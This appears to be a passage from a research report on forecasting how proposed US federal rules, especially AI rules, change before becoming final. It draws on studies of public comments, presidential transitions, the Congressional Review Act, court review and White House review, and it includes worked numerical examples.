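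Cost estimates offer a different way to look for direction, because agencies often estimate a rule's cost both when they propose it and when they finalize it. The Cato Institute compared these estimates for 160 final rules from 2012 and 2013, leaving out routine FAA rules. The average estimate rose by $137.1 million. A few rules with very large increases drove that average:

| Change in estimated cost | Rules | Share | Total change |
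|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 74 | 46% | +$35.6 billion |
| Did not change | 40 | 25% | None |
| Fell | 46 | 28% | −$13.7 billion |

The median change was zero, and 40 of the 160 rules had no change. Increases were more common than decreases, but a forecast that the typical rule's estimate would rise by $137 million would have been far too high.

A higher cost estimate also doesn't necessarily mean a stricter rule. The Cato Institute notes that an agency may add an analysis that the proposal lacked, or update its figures with new information, without changing the requirements. An estimate can even rise while a rule narrows. Suppose an agency proposes that 40,000 employers test their hiring software for bias, at an estimated $2,000 each, or $80 million in total. Commenters then show that a test costs $15,000. The agency responds by exempting all but 8,000 employers, and the estimate still rises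 to $120 million.

The 160 rules also exclude proposals that agencies never finalized. If agencies tend to abandon their most expensive proposals, this sample would omit the largest reductions in cost.

### What a forecaster can use

For a question about wording, forecasters can reasonably expect 32 to 57 percent of proposed obligations to be recognizable in the final rule, if there is one. If 75 percent of proposed rules are finalized, a typical proposed obligation has a 24 to 43 percent chance of reaching a final rule in recognizable form.

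This range is for the average obligation and may not fit the one a forecaster is asked about. Agencies can drop a reporting detail more easily than a rule's central duty, because a bias-testing rule would have no purpose without a bias test. A forecaster can reasonably put the central duty's chance of surviving in substance well above 57 percent if the rule is finalized, though neither study measured central duties separately.

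The range also doesn't predict how much of an individual rule will survive. An overall survival rate of 32 percent could mean that every rule keeps about a third of its obligations, or that a third of rules keep almost everything and the rest keep almost nothing. The obligations in one rule, like proposals published as a package, are likely to survive or disappear together, for example when an agency drops an entire section.

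The figures also apply only loosely to AI rules. Of the 17,198 proposed rules in DOCKET, only six came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, both of which work on AI policy. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices that use AI, contributed 440, but that count includes its rules on food and drugs.

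None of the studies provides a base rate for narrowing. The 68 percent of obligations that disappeared in Leahey's count should not be read as the chance that a rule will be weakened, nor the 46 percent of rules with higher cost estimates as the chance that one will be strengthened. A forecaster who needs such a rate has to build it by comparing the same agency's past proposals with its final rules. Language models can do a first pass of this comparison cheaply. Spangher and colleagues spent about $68 to extract provisions from some 40,000 documents and $28 to match them. Their model was often inconsistent about which edits were substantive, so a person should still read the clauses that determine whether a rule counts as narrowed.

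## Do public comments predict what changes?

When a comment period closes, a forecaster can read what people asked the agency to change, often months before the final rule appears. These requests are more useful for forecasting than the number of comments or who wrote them. A large number of comments shows that a rule is contested, but it doesn't reliably show which clauses will change or in which direction.

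### How many people comment

Fan and Yao tested whether the obligations that attract the most comments are the ones that change. They chose 36 EPA rulemakings, favoring those that had drawn a lot of attention, and collected 70,075 comments on them from 2010 to 2022. They used a language model to identify which obligations each comment addressed, so that a letter attacking the whole rule would not count toward every clause. Seven rulemakings produced no usable obligations, mostly because they created no new duties. The other 29 contained 12,243 proposed obligations.

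Commenters addressed only 684 of these obligations, or 5.6 percent, and only 168 attracted five or more commenters. The EPA edited, modified or dropped 69.0 percent of those 168, compared with 51.5 percent of all the others. The odds of revision were therefore about 2.1 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations (2.23 versus 1.06). When Fan and Yao reread the revised obligations without seeing the software's labels, they judged that 100 of the 168 had changed enough to alter what a company would have to do.

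The odds ratio of 2.1 comes from pooling all the rulemakings. When Fan and Yao compared obligations only within the same rulemaking, it fell to 1.54, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship, a slightly negative one, or one stronger than the pooled figure. The interval is wide partly because few obligations drew heavy comment, and a single docket supplied 44 of the 168 obligations.

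A pooled ratio can mislead. Suppose an agency finalizes two rules with 100 obligations each, revising 80 percent of the contested rule and 40 percent of the uncontested one.

| | Revised, heavy comment | Revised, little or no comment |
|---|---|---|
| Contested rule | 32 of 40 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Quiet rule | 4 of 10 (40%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| Both rules together | 36 of 50 (72%) | 84 of 150 (56%) |

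Comments make no difference within either rule, yet the pooled odds ratio is 2.0, because the contested rule has both more comments and more changes. Real rules could easily follow this pattern. High costs or a doubtful legal basis give people a reason to comment and give the White House and the agency's own lawyers a reason to demand changes.

The EPA revised about 6,300 of the obligations, and commenters had not addressed at least 89 percent of those. Of the 210 obligations it dropped, only three had drawn any comment, compared with about 12 expected if dropping were unrelated to comments. The language model may have missed general complaints that influenced the agency, and the study's method probably undercounted dropped obligations. Even so, a forecaster who expects changes only where people have commented will miss most of them.

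The relationship also varied over time. Among rules proposed from 2010 to 2012, the EPA revised heavily discussed obligations 35 percentage points more often than the rest. The gap shrank to 5.5 points for rules proposed from 2016 to 2018 and reversed for those from 2019 to 2022, though that last group included only 12 heavily discussed obligations. For rules finalized during President Trump's first term, the odds ratio within rulemakings was 0.37. Fan and Yao call these comparisons exploratory, and the first-term figure comes from five rulemakings. They are still a reason not to apply the pooled ratio to AI rules under the second Trump administration, which has limited public participation in ways Hart-Curran and Kranz describe as "broad and novel".

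### Mass campaigns

The number of comments is even less informative when most are copies. About 25 million of the 42.3 million comments in Spangher and colleagues' DOCKET dataset concern a single 2017 FCC proceeding on internet regulation. Many came from mass campaigns, in which an organization gives supporters a text to submit.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) describes a study of about 1,000 such campaigns on 21 rules that the EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. The median campaign produced 408 submissions, and the typical letter was about 220 words long. The researchers compared these campaigns with comments that companies and organizations wrote themselves, which were often longer and more technical. They checked whether each request matched what the EPA did on five points: who the rule covered, which substances it covered, the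 outcomes it required, its dates, and its monitoring and reporting standards.

The EPA's changes were consistent with 42 percent of what the companies and organizations requested and 26 percent of what the mass campaigns requested. The EPA acknowledged 79 percent of the organizations' comments and 81 percent of the campaigns', but it referred to an organization's comment 14 times on average and to a campaign's only three times. The 42 and 26 percent figures don't measure influence directly, because the EPA may have had its own reasons for making a requested change. The campaigns also tended to ask for stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter duties or later deadlines, so the gap between the two figures may partly reflect what each side wanted.

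Near-identical letters do not explain Fan and Yao's pooled result. They made up about a third of the comments that addressed a specific obligation, but counting each group of them once widened the gap in revision rates from 17.5 to 21 percentage points. Such groups may become harder to identify now that people use language models to draft comments, since a campaign can give every supporter a different text. A campaign might also work indirectly, by persuading elected officials to pressure the agency, which *Policy Influence* considers. In that case, the officials' letters and hearings would predict changes better than the size of the campaign.

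### What the comments ask for

Fan and Yao found no sign that the EPA was more likely to revise obligations that commenters opposed than those they supported. The agency revised 62.3 percent of the obligations with at least one opposing commenter and 68.3 percent of those with at least one supporter. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would still appear about 15 percent of the time. Some obligations had both supporters and opponents and counted in both groups, which makes the comparison less clear.

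Agencies may still respond to objections despite this result. "Revised" covers changes in any direction, whether the EPA loosened a clause for industry or tightened it for environmental groups. Opposition is also too common to be a useful signal by itself, since 59.5 percent of the comments opposed the proposal and 25.8 percent supported it.

Specific requests are more informative. Shapiro read the explanations that agencies published with 12 economically significant final rules, most of them from 2010 and 2011. The rules received an average of 1,126 comments each, which the agencies grouped into 708 issues in total, or about 59 per rule. Shapiro recorded what the commenters wanted on each issue and whether the agency agreed.

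| Commenters wanted | Agency agreed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer language | 81 of 149 | 54% |
| A less strict rule | 83 of 202 | 41% |
| A stricter rule | 95 of 268 | 35% |

Agencies agreed with 38 percent of requests for substantive changes and 54 percent of requests for clarifications, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in agreement rates between requests for looser and stricter rules could be due to chance. Across all types of issue, agencies agreed 42 percent of the time, but in about one in eleven of those cases they changed nothing, either because the proposal already dealt with the concern or because the statute did not allow the change. Agencies therefore changed their rules on about 38 percent of all the issues.

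Whether one commenter or several raised an issue made no difference to the outcome, although agencies' replies were more than twice as long when several did. This is further evidence against relying on comment counts to predict changes.

Agencies agreed with only 14 percent of objections to their legal authority, even though they answered these at much greater length. Shapiro points out that such objections usually attack all or most of a rule, so an agency that accepted one would withdraw the proposal instead of finalizing it. His sample contains only final rules, so it would miss those cases. Strong legal objections may therefore help predict withdrawal even if they are poor predictors of edits. Some commenters also write mainly for a future judge. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes organized groups "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

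Shapiro studied only twelve rules and left out four others because each had more than 2,500 comments. Agreement was 61 percent for the three rules finalized under President George W. Bush and 34 percent for the nine finalized under President Obama. His rates are a starting point for forecasting changes to an AI rule, but they could be very inaccurate for one that attracts tens of thousands of comments.

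### When an agency answers a comment

Agencies often discuss a comment at length and then leave the text as it was. Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examines 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and finds that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text, according to a summary by Tran and colleagues. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record that will hold up in court while keeping the policy they wanted, and that they often cite comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. The law encourages this. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court described responding to comments as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act, whereas courts had previously treated it as part of judging whether a rule was arbitrary (Levin 2025).

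In DOCKET, agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. For most of the others, they only acknowledged the comment or their position was unclear. The combined 36 percent for full and partial agreement is close to the results of two other studies. In Love's, one-third of citations came with a change, and in Shapiro's, 38 percent of issues led to one. The three studies count different things, so the match may be partly luck, but about one in three is still a reasonable first estimate for a substantive point that the agency takes up. The rate for all comments must be lower, because Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18 percent of comments to any response.

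The study also used a language model to compare comments with the provisions they matched in the final rules and to judge whether the agency had adopted each comment's language or its substance.

| Provision in the final rule | Adopted the comment's wording | Adopted the substance in other words |
|---|---|---|
| Modified from the proposal | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| New | 26% | 32% |

People checked 51 of the cases that the model had labeled as direct borrowing and confirmed 80 percent. A larger problem for a forecaster is that these percentages cover only comments that matched a provision the agency had changed or added, which leaves out all the comments on provisions that stayed the same. For new provisions, the software looked for comments that resembled the final text, so a high rate of shared wording is partly a result of the search. The 26 percent figure is therefore not the chance that a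 trade association proposing a new exemption will see its own words in the rule.

Spangher and colleagues found that agencies adopted the wording of 74 percent of the comments they agreed with and 2.6 percent of those they disagreed with. This finding helps explain a final rule but not predict it, because agencies normally publish their replies to comments with the final text.

### Do businesses get more of what they want?

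Researchers disagree about whether agencies favor business commenters. Two early studies that Shapiro reviews found little evidence that they do. Golden (1998) examined 11 rules from three agencies and found that a commenter's identity did not affect whether the agency changed its rule. Nixon, Howard and DeWitt (2002) reached a similar conclusion about the Securities and Exchange Commission. But Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) studied 40 rules with a low public profile at four agencies and found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not. Businesses had submitted over 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups only 6 percent, so any influence by public interest groups would have been harder to detect.

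*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) found an even greater imbalance in 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Industry submitted 81 percent of the comments, while public interest groups submitted 4 percent and took no part in more than half of the rules. Law students coded the significant comments and changes that the EPA described in each final rule, and 83 percent of the changes weakened the rule.

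That figure is almost the same as industry's share of the comments, so it doesn't prove favoritism. The success rates are better evidence. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one, so the odds of success were at least twice as high for requests to weaken. In Shapiro's sample, they were only about 1.3 times as high, a difference that could have been due to chance.

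Some of the coding behind the higher ratio was unreliable. For changes that favored public interest groups, the score for agreement between coders fell as low as 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. Wagner and colleagues also assumed that every weakening change came from industry, and they could not separate large changes from small ones. Still, both studies may be right about the rules they examined. Air-toxics standards are technical and get little public attention, while Shapiro's rules were expensive and prominent. Commenters on Shapiro's rules asked for stricter rules more often than looser ones, and agencies granted slightly more requests to tighten (95) than to loosen (83).

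Industry could have a real advantage without controlling the agency. Companies may supply better information about costs and technology. Agencies may also propose more than they want so that they have something to concede. Shapiro raises this possibility, as do Wagner and colleagues. The logical outgrowth test also favors commenters who ask for deletions.

Fan and Yao offer another explanation, that organizations and individuals comment on different rules. Among heavily discussed obligations that the EPA had revised, organizations were the majority of commenters on 87 percent of those with only editorial changes, but on 57 percent of those with substantive changes. One would expect the opposite if organizations were winning the important changes. However, Fan and Yao had to guess from comment titles which commenters were organizations, and a stricter method left only four obligations where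 organizations were the majority. The difference was also statistically inconclusive among obligations in the same rulemaking, so it deserves little weight in a forecast.

Comments may understate the influence of business, because a company that gets what it wants before the agency proposes a rule has nothing left to request. In the air-toxics rules, the EPA recorded an average of 84 informal contacts with industry per rule before the proposal and 0.7 with public interest groups. In *Deliberative Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) studied 125 rules at the EPA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the FCC, and found a good deal of influential participation before and after the comment period. They warn against generalizing from one agency, because the three handled this participation so differently. That is a problem for forecasts of AI regulations, since so much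 of the research on comments is about the EPA.

### Comments on AI proposals

Tran and colleagues provide the closest look at who comments on AI policy and what they submit. They collected 13,698 comments from their 40 federal AI dockets and removed near-duplicates, supplementary attachments and comments under two pages, which left 2,664. They extracted the sources each comment cited. Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

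Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, though they often represent the same companies. Across all types of organizations, a small group of 38 commenters made 55 percent of the citations to a commenter's own work.

These figures measure the evidence that commenters supplied, not their influence, which Tran and colleagues could not test because many of the dockets had not led to a regulation. A company might cite little and still win a change with one credible cost estimate or through private meetings. More citations could also fail to persuade an agency that has already decided. Some indirect evidence suggests that substance helps. For example, the study cites a survey of 115 former EPA regulators in which respondents said they valued data and technical recommendations. But nobody has yet shown that a well-sourced comment on an AI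 rule is more likely to succeed.

The dockets also include requests for information, which have no proposed text to change. The study can help a forecaster find the organizations whose comments are worth reading, but it does not measure how often AI agencies accept the changes that commenters request.

### How much weight to give each signal

The content of the requests deserves the most weight. A forecaster can group the comments into distinct requests and start from Shapiro's rates: 54 percent for a clarification, 38 percent for a substantive change and 14 percent for an objection to the agency's authority. These rates apply only if the rule becomes final. If the chance of that is 75 percent, the first two fall to about 41 and 28 percent.

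The mix of requests can also help predict the direction of change. Suppose the comments on a rule requiring bias tests for hiring software contain 30 distinct requests to loosen it and 10 to tighten it. At Shapiro's acceptance rates of 41 and 35 percent, the agency would accept about 12 of the first group and 3.5 of the second, so 78 percent of the accepted changes would loosen the rule. If the agency accepted both groups at the same rate, the share would be 75 percent. At rates of 67 and 45 percent, close to those in the air-toxics rules, it would be 82 percent. The mix of requests matters far more here than any bias toward one side. But the calculation counts all changes equally, and a single change, such as a higher threshold, could matter more than all the others combined.

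The forecast deserves a smaller adjustment for who makes the request. If a request to tighten a rule has a 35 percent chance of success, a comparable request to loosen it would have about a 41 percent chance with an odds ratio of 1.3, or 52 percent with a ratio of 2. The lower ratio is better for a prominent AI rule because it comes from prominent rules. The higher ratio suits a technical standard that few people outside the industry notice.

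The number of comments deserves the least weight. The pooled odds ratio of 2.1, which would raise a clause's chance of revision from 50 to 68 percent, is reasonable to use only if the forecaster has no other information about how contested the rule is. Otherwise the relevant ratio is 1.54, but it is so uncertain that a cautious forecaster might use about 1.25, which raises the chance from 50 to 56 percent. Additional copies of the same letter should not change the estimate.

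## Do elections, lawsuits and White House review predict change?

Agencies sometimes change or drop a proposal for reasons largely unrelated to public comments. The president who wanted the rule may lose an election, a court may limit the agency's powers, or White House reviewers may object to the draft. Of these, a change of president has the best-documented effect on whether a proposal survives. Lawsuits mostly affect rules that are already final. White House review changes many drafts, but outsiders rarely learn how until the agency publishes the text.

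### When the presidency or Congress changes hands

Unfinished proposals are the easiest part of a predecessor's program to undo, because a new president's appointees can usually withdraw them for any reason and without asking for comments. To repeal a final rule, the appointees normally have to go through notice and comment again. In August 1992, for example, the Transportation Department proposed to loosen its limits on how long truck drivers could stay on the road between breaks. President George H. W. Bush lost the election that November, and the Clinton administration scrapped the proposal two weeks after taking office.

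O'Connell looked for this pattern across the government in Unified Agenda entries from 1983 to 2003. Withdrawals by cabinet departments were highest in 1995, after Republicans won control of Congress, and in 2001, after George W. Bush succeeded Clinton. Executive agencies outside the cabinet also withdrew many more rules in 1995, though the Internal Revenue Service accounted for most of that increase. The Interior Department's withdrawals peaked in 2001, but some agencies, including the EPA, withdrew more rules after Congress changed hands than after the presidency did. The EPA's withdrawals peaked in 1995, while Clinton was still in office. One likely reason is that a hostile majority in Congress can hold hearings and cut budgets, which may persuade an agency to give up a proposal the president still supports.

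The effect is less certain in O'Connell's statistical model, which covered eight agencies and controlled for the party in power. It estimates 16 percent more withdrawals in a president's first year and 22 percent more in the first year after Congress changed hands. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the 95 percent confidence intervals run from a 20 percent decrease to a 69 percent increase for a new president, and from a 13 percent decrease to a 71 percent increase for a new majority in Congress. The model may understate the effect of elections, because it left out the IRS and counted 1989 as a first year, when one Republican president succeeded another.

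Independent agencies withdrew fewer rules than other agencies, most clearly under Clinton. In most cases, presidents at the time could remove the leaders of independent agencies only for cause. The difference in withdrawals may not hold today, because independent agencies must now send their significant rules to the White House for review.

The change of president in 2025 had a clearer effect. In *Trump Regulatory Agenda Swings the Pendulum Against Crucial Protections*, the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors stronger regulation, traced the rules in the Biden administration's last Agenda to the first one under President Trump, which came out in September 2025.

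| What happened | Rules |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 402 |
| Moved from the proposed stage to "long-term" | 222 |
| Moved from the final stage to "long-term" | 113 |
| Moved to the inactive list | 239 |

The last Biden Agenda listed 2,878 active and long-term rules, according to Dobkin's totals. The new administration withdrew about 14 percent of them, and withdrew or sidelined about 34 percent. Both shares are slightly too high because the Center for Progressive Reform's counts include rules that were already inactive. Bellodi and colleagues found an average withdrawal rate of 0.86 percent a month, which would amount to 6 or 7 percent over eight or nine months, so the change of president roughly doubled the rate.

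Agencies had never published many of these rules as proposals. Of the 54 actions the Justice Department withdrew in September 2025, only 16 had appeared in the Federal Register, according to The Marijuana Herald's *U.S. Department of Justice Withdraws Dozens of Proposed Rules*. But new presidents also withdraw prominent published proposals. The 2025 withdrawals included a proposed ban on menthol cigarettes, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's Spring 2025 Unified Agenda* (2025). Several federal AI rules also ended after the 2024 election.

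The 14 percent average also doesn't show how much the risk of withdrawal depends on whether the new president opposes the rule. Suppose a fifth of the inherited rules conflict with the new president's program, and agencies withdraw half of those but only 5 percent of the rest. The overall rate is still 14 percent, but the rules that conflict with the program are ten times as likely to be withdrawn as the others. For a controversial AI rule, a forecaster should look at what the new president has said about it before using the average.

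Proposals that survive a transition tend to take longer. O'Connell and Jacob Gersen found that a change in the White House or Congress after an agency published its proposal lengthened the process. New presidents need time to appoint agency leaders and have the Senate confirm them. The published version of O'Connell's study (2008) found that ten agencies issued about 25 percent fewer proposals in a president's first year.

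The slower an agency is, the more often its proposals are still unfinished when an election comes. Among the eight agencies O'Connell timed between 1995 and 2003, the Commerce Department was the fastest, averaging 215 days from proposal to final rule, and the FCC was the slowest, averaging 882. At that pace, an FCC rule proposed more than about nineteen months into a four-year presidential term would still be pending when the term ended.

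### The rush before a president leaves

Agencies hurry to finish rules before a president leaves office because final rules are harder to undo than unfinished ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the last 120 days of each presidency with the same months in other years. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2018) reports that agencies under Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama published about 2.5 times as many economically significant rules in those final months. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2023) reports about three times as many at the end of Trump's first term, or 2.6 times as many without rules on COVID-19.

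The rush seems to be much weaker among ordinary rules. O'Connell's model, which covers rules of every size, implies that agencies completed only about 29 percent more rules between November and January of a president's last year than in the same months of other years. Congressional elections may cause a similar rush. Clinton's cabinet departments finished more rules between the 1994 midterms and when the new Republican majority took office than in the same months of any other year of his presidency, including his last.

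These figures count published rules and don't directly measure the chance that a pending proposal becomes final. As a rough conversion, about 3 percent of the rules in progress usually become final each month, or about 11 percent over four months. At 2.5 times that monthly rate, about 27 percent would become final over four months. The estimate assumes that agencies have about as many rules in progress as usual, and it would be too high for a rule that isn't a priority for the outgoing president.

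The rush has also started to come earlier. Revesz (2025), who ran OIRA, the White House review office, under Biden, describes in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* how the administration tried to publish its priority rules by the spring of its last year, partly to protect them from the next Congress. Agencies issued about 61 economically significant rules in April and May 2024, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats*. If later administrations do the same, a proposal still unfinished in the summer of a presidential election year may be one the White House was willing to risk losing.

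### Regulatory freezes

New presidents usually begin by freezing their predecessor's unfinished rules. Trump did so on January 20, 2025, with the memorandum *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (Federal Register, 2025). As *Taking Stock of the Trump Administration's Regulatory Freeze* (2025) explains, he told agencies to issue no rule until one of his appointees had approved it and to withdraw rules they had sent to the Federal Register but not yet published. He also asked them to consider postponing the effective dates of some recent rules by 60 days.

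The next day, OIRA's database listed 25 drafts as withdrawn from White House review and 24 as still under review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *More Withdrawn Rulemakings* (2025). Agencies had withdrawn about half of the drafts within a day, although the memorandum did not strictly require them to do so at that stage. These drafts were probably not the Biden administration's main priorities. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, said in E&E News' *Trump's regs freeze trips up Biden's green rules* that the outgoing officials had expected a freeze and worked to publish their priorities before it.

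Rules that are about to be published are much less likely to be withdrawn. The Office of the Federal Register puts documents on "public inspection", a preview anyone can read, shortly before publishing them. In *Quantifying the Effects of Humane Society v. Department of Agriculture*, Febrizio (2022) counted how many documents new administrations withdrew at this stage in the second half of January.

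| Type of document | Pulled in 2017 | Pulled in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Final rules | 14 of 157 (8.9%) | 3 of 86 (3.5%) |
| Proposed rules | 3 of 75 (4.0%) | 3 of 49 (6.1%) |
| All documents, including notices | 42 of 1,219 (3.4%) | 18 of 1,026 (1.8%) |

The risk of withdrawal for final rules has probably fallen since then. In July 2022 a federal appeals court held that the Agriculture Department acted unlawfully when it withdrew a final rule from public inspection without notice and comment. A forecaster who sees a final AI rule on public inspection can now be fairly confident that it will be published, even if a new president takes office the next day.

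### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can overturn a recently published rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. This takes a simple majority in both chambers, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and the president's agreement. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025) explains the Act's "lookback window", which gives the next session of Congress a fresh chance to cancel rules issued in the last 60 working days of the previous session. A new president and a Congress of the same party can therefore cancel rules from the end of the previous administration.

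For two decades Congress hardly used the Act. Brugger (2026), in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*, and Ballotpedia (2025) give these totals:

| President | Resolutions signed |
|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 1 |
| Obama | 0 |
| Trump, first term | 16 |
| Biden | 3 |
| Trump, 2025 | 22 |

The 22 resolutions from 2025 are more than half of the 42 ever enacted. In February 2026, Brugger reported that Republicans were preparing several more, including one against a ban on new mining near a wilderness area in Minnesota.

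Even so, Congress cancels only a small share of late rules. Febrizio counted 864 rules that Obama's agencies issued between the 2016 election and Trump's inauguration. Even if all 16 resolutions from Trump's first term had targeted those rules, Congress would have canceled fewer than 2 percent of them. Prominent rules are at higher risk, since Congress has little reason to spend time on routine ones.

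Party control matters more than any other condition, because presidents rarely agree to cancel their own agencies' rules. Biden vetoed 11 repeal resolutions in 2023 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. Trump could also veto resolutions from the Democratic majority elected in the November 2026 midterms.

Congress has also started to use the Act against decisions that agencies never treated as rules. In 2025 it canceled EPA waivers that had let California set stricter vehicle emissions standards, although GAO and the Senate parliamentarian had said the waivers were not rules. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) argues that this broader use breaks the law and threatens decisions that people have long relied on. If this use continues, Congress could also cancel AI guidance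 that an agency never submitted as a rule.

### Threatened suits, filed suits and rulings

The threat of a lawsuit can change a rule before it is final, because the agency has to prepare its defense in advance. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* explains that under "hard look" review, an agency must have a strong enough justification when it adopts a rule and cannot supply a better one later. If commenters expose a gap in the evidence, the agency can gather more, narrow the clause or drop it. Suppose an agency proposes bias tests for employers with 50 or more staff but has cost data only for those with 250 or more. Raising the threshold to 250 would be quicker than collecting new data and would make the rule easier to defend in court.

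Agencies rarely say that they changed a rule because they feared losing in court, so it is hard to measure how often this happens. The Interior Department took longer to finish rules after courts became more demanding in the 1970s, but it finalized almost as large a share of its proposals as before. This suggests that the threat of a lawsuit delays rules more than it stops them, though that share doesn't account for rules the department never proposed.

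Agencies can also respond by making a rule easier to defend. Revesz found that they have increasingly added severability clauses, which are meant to keep the rest of a rule in place if a court strikes down one part. They have also written more about earlier regulations that resemble the new one, to show they are not claiming a new power. A proposal with a detailed severability discussion probably comes from an agency that expects a lawsuit and plans to go ahead anyway.

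Lawsuits seldom help predict what a federal agency will do with a proposed rule, because opponents generally can't sue until the rule is final. A state AI law is final once the governor signs it, so opponents can sue before it takes effect, and the legislature may amend it while the case is pending. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued Colorado over its AI law.

A lawsuit against a controversial federal rule is also weak evidence that the rule will be struck down, because such suits are now routine. Revesz describes how state attorneys general regularly sue presidents of the other party. In an invented example, 100 major rules become final and courts eventually strike down 20. Opponents must have sued over all 20, but they also sued over 64 of the 80 that survived. A rule that has been challenged then has a 24 percent chance of being struck down (20 of 84), only slightly above the 20 percent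 chance for all the rules. The choice of court and the judge's early decisions are more informative. In *Ohio v. EPA*, for example, 12 of the 23 states covered by the air-pollution rule had won individual pauses before the Supreme Court considered whether the rule could still apply to the other 11.

A ruling against an agency is much stronger evidence, but it usually doesn't end the policy. Jordan (2000), in *Ossification Revisited*, examined 61 rules that courts had sent back to agencies and found that the agencies recovered all but five (8 percent). With so few cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 18 percent. Jordan concluded that court review interferes with agencies less than its critics claim, though he accepted that it may discourage them from attempting complex rules.

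An agency can take a long time to recover from a loss in court. If the court vacates the rule, nobody has to comply while the agency works on a replacement. If the court sends the rule back without vacating it, the rule stays in force and the agency has less reason to hurry. In a law review note on rules sent back this way, Daugirdas found that agencies generally respond slowly and sometimes never do. Forecasters therefore need separate estimates of whether the agency will eventually get its policy and whether the rule will be in force on a given date.

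Jordan's result also assumes that the agency still wants the rule. If a new president takes office while the agency is rewriting it, the court defeat makes it easy for the new leadership to drop the policy. An AI rule that loses in court shortly before the presidency changes party is therefore much less likely to recover than Jordan's 92 percent suggests.

### What the end of Chevron deference changed

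Jordan studied rules from a time when courts gave agencies more freedom to interpret the law. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright* in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Courts still review an agency's policy choices under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, and Bolinder (2026) argues in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* that this review should remain highly deferential.

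An agency that loses in court can often fix a poor explanation by writing a better one, but it cannot give itself a power that Congress withheld. If more defeats now concern legal authority, fewer rules should recover than in Jordan's study.

AI rules are especially vulnerable to lawsuits because agencies often have to base them on statutes that do not mention AI. They may also face the "major questions doctrine", which the Supreme Court announced in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before using an old statute to claim a new power that would transform its authority. A rule that requires a license to train large AI models would be at much greater risk of being struck down than one that explains how existing medical-device requirements apply to software.

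In another 2024 case, *Corner Post*, the Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing starts when a rule injures the plaintiff, not when the agency publishes it. A company founded years after an AI rule became final may therefore be able to challenge it.

Nobody yet knows how large these effects are. Revesz cites scholars who disagree widely about *Loper Bright*, partly because the decision does not make clear which questions remain policy choices for the agency. The Center for Progressive Reform points out that policy swung very widely in the first presidential transition after the decision, although some supporters of ending *Chevron* deference had expected smaller swings. Forecasters can reasonably lower their estimate of an AI rule's chance of surviving in court if the rule rests on a new reading of an old statute, but they have no measured rate to use.

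### White House review

OIRA records how each of its reviews ended, so outsiders can count how often drafts change. *Behind Closed Doors at the White House* (Steinzor, Patoka and Goodwin, 2011) found that roughly two-thirds of drafts changed during review under George W. Bush and about three-quarters in the early Obama years. These shares overstate OIRA's influence on policy, because a draft counts as changed whether reviewers corrected a sentence or removed a requirement. They also combine reviews held before the comment period with reviews held after it, and only the later reviews can make a final rule differ from its proposal.

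Companies and other groups can ask to meet OIRA during a review, and OIRA publishes a list of these meetings. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that they were more likely to change when groups had lobbied OIRA. Change was also more likely when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. The meetings may not have caused the changes, since groups tend to lobby on rules that are already controversial. But the meetings are useful to a forecaster because they become public before the final rule does. If only AI companies have met OIRA about a draft, some narrowing becomes more likely.

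The president's general policy on regulation also affects a rule's chances. Trump's order of January 31, 2025 requires agencies to repeal at least ten existing rules for each new one and to keep the total cost of new rules well below zero. Agencies issued 43 economically significant final rules in the first year of his second term, compared with 70 in Biden's first year and 54 in Obama's. An AI rule that adds costs therefore faces more obstacles than one that removes them, but it can still succeed. In the 2026 Agenda, agencies classified 45 of their 173 active major rules as "regulatory", meaning they add costs, and 74 as "deregulatory". A forecaster can check which label an AI rule has.

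### Statutory deadlines

Congress sometimes sets a deadline for an agency to issue a rule. Gersen and O'Connell found that such deadlines shorten rulemaking. A deadline gives supporters grounds to sue if the agency does nothing, and it can also protect a rule from a freeze. George W. Bush's 2001 freeze made an exception for agencies with statutory or court-ordered deadlines.

Agencies still miss many deadlines. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required 452 actions from the EPA. GAO reported in 2005 that the agency had completed most of them, but many were late. A deadline should therefore raise the chance that a rule is finalized at all more than the chance that it is finalized on time.

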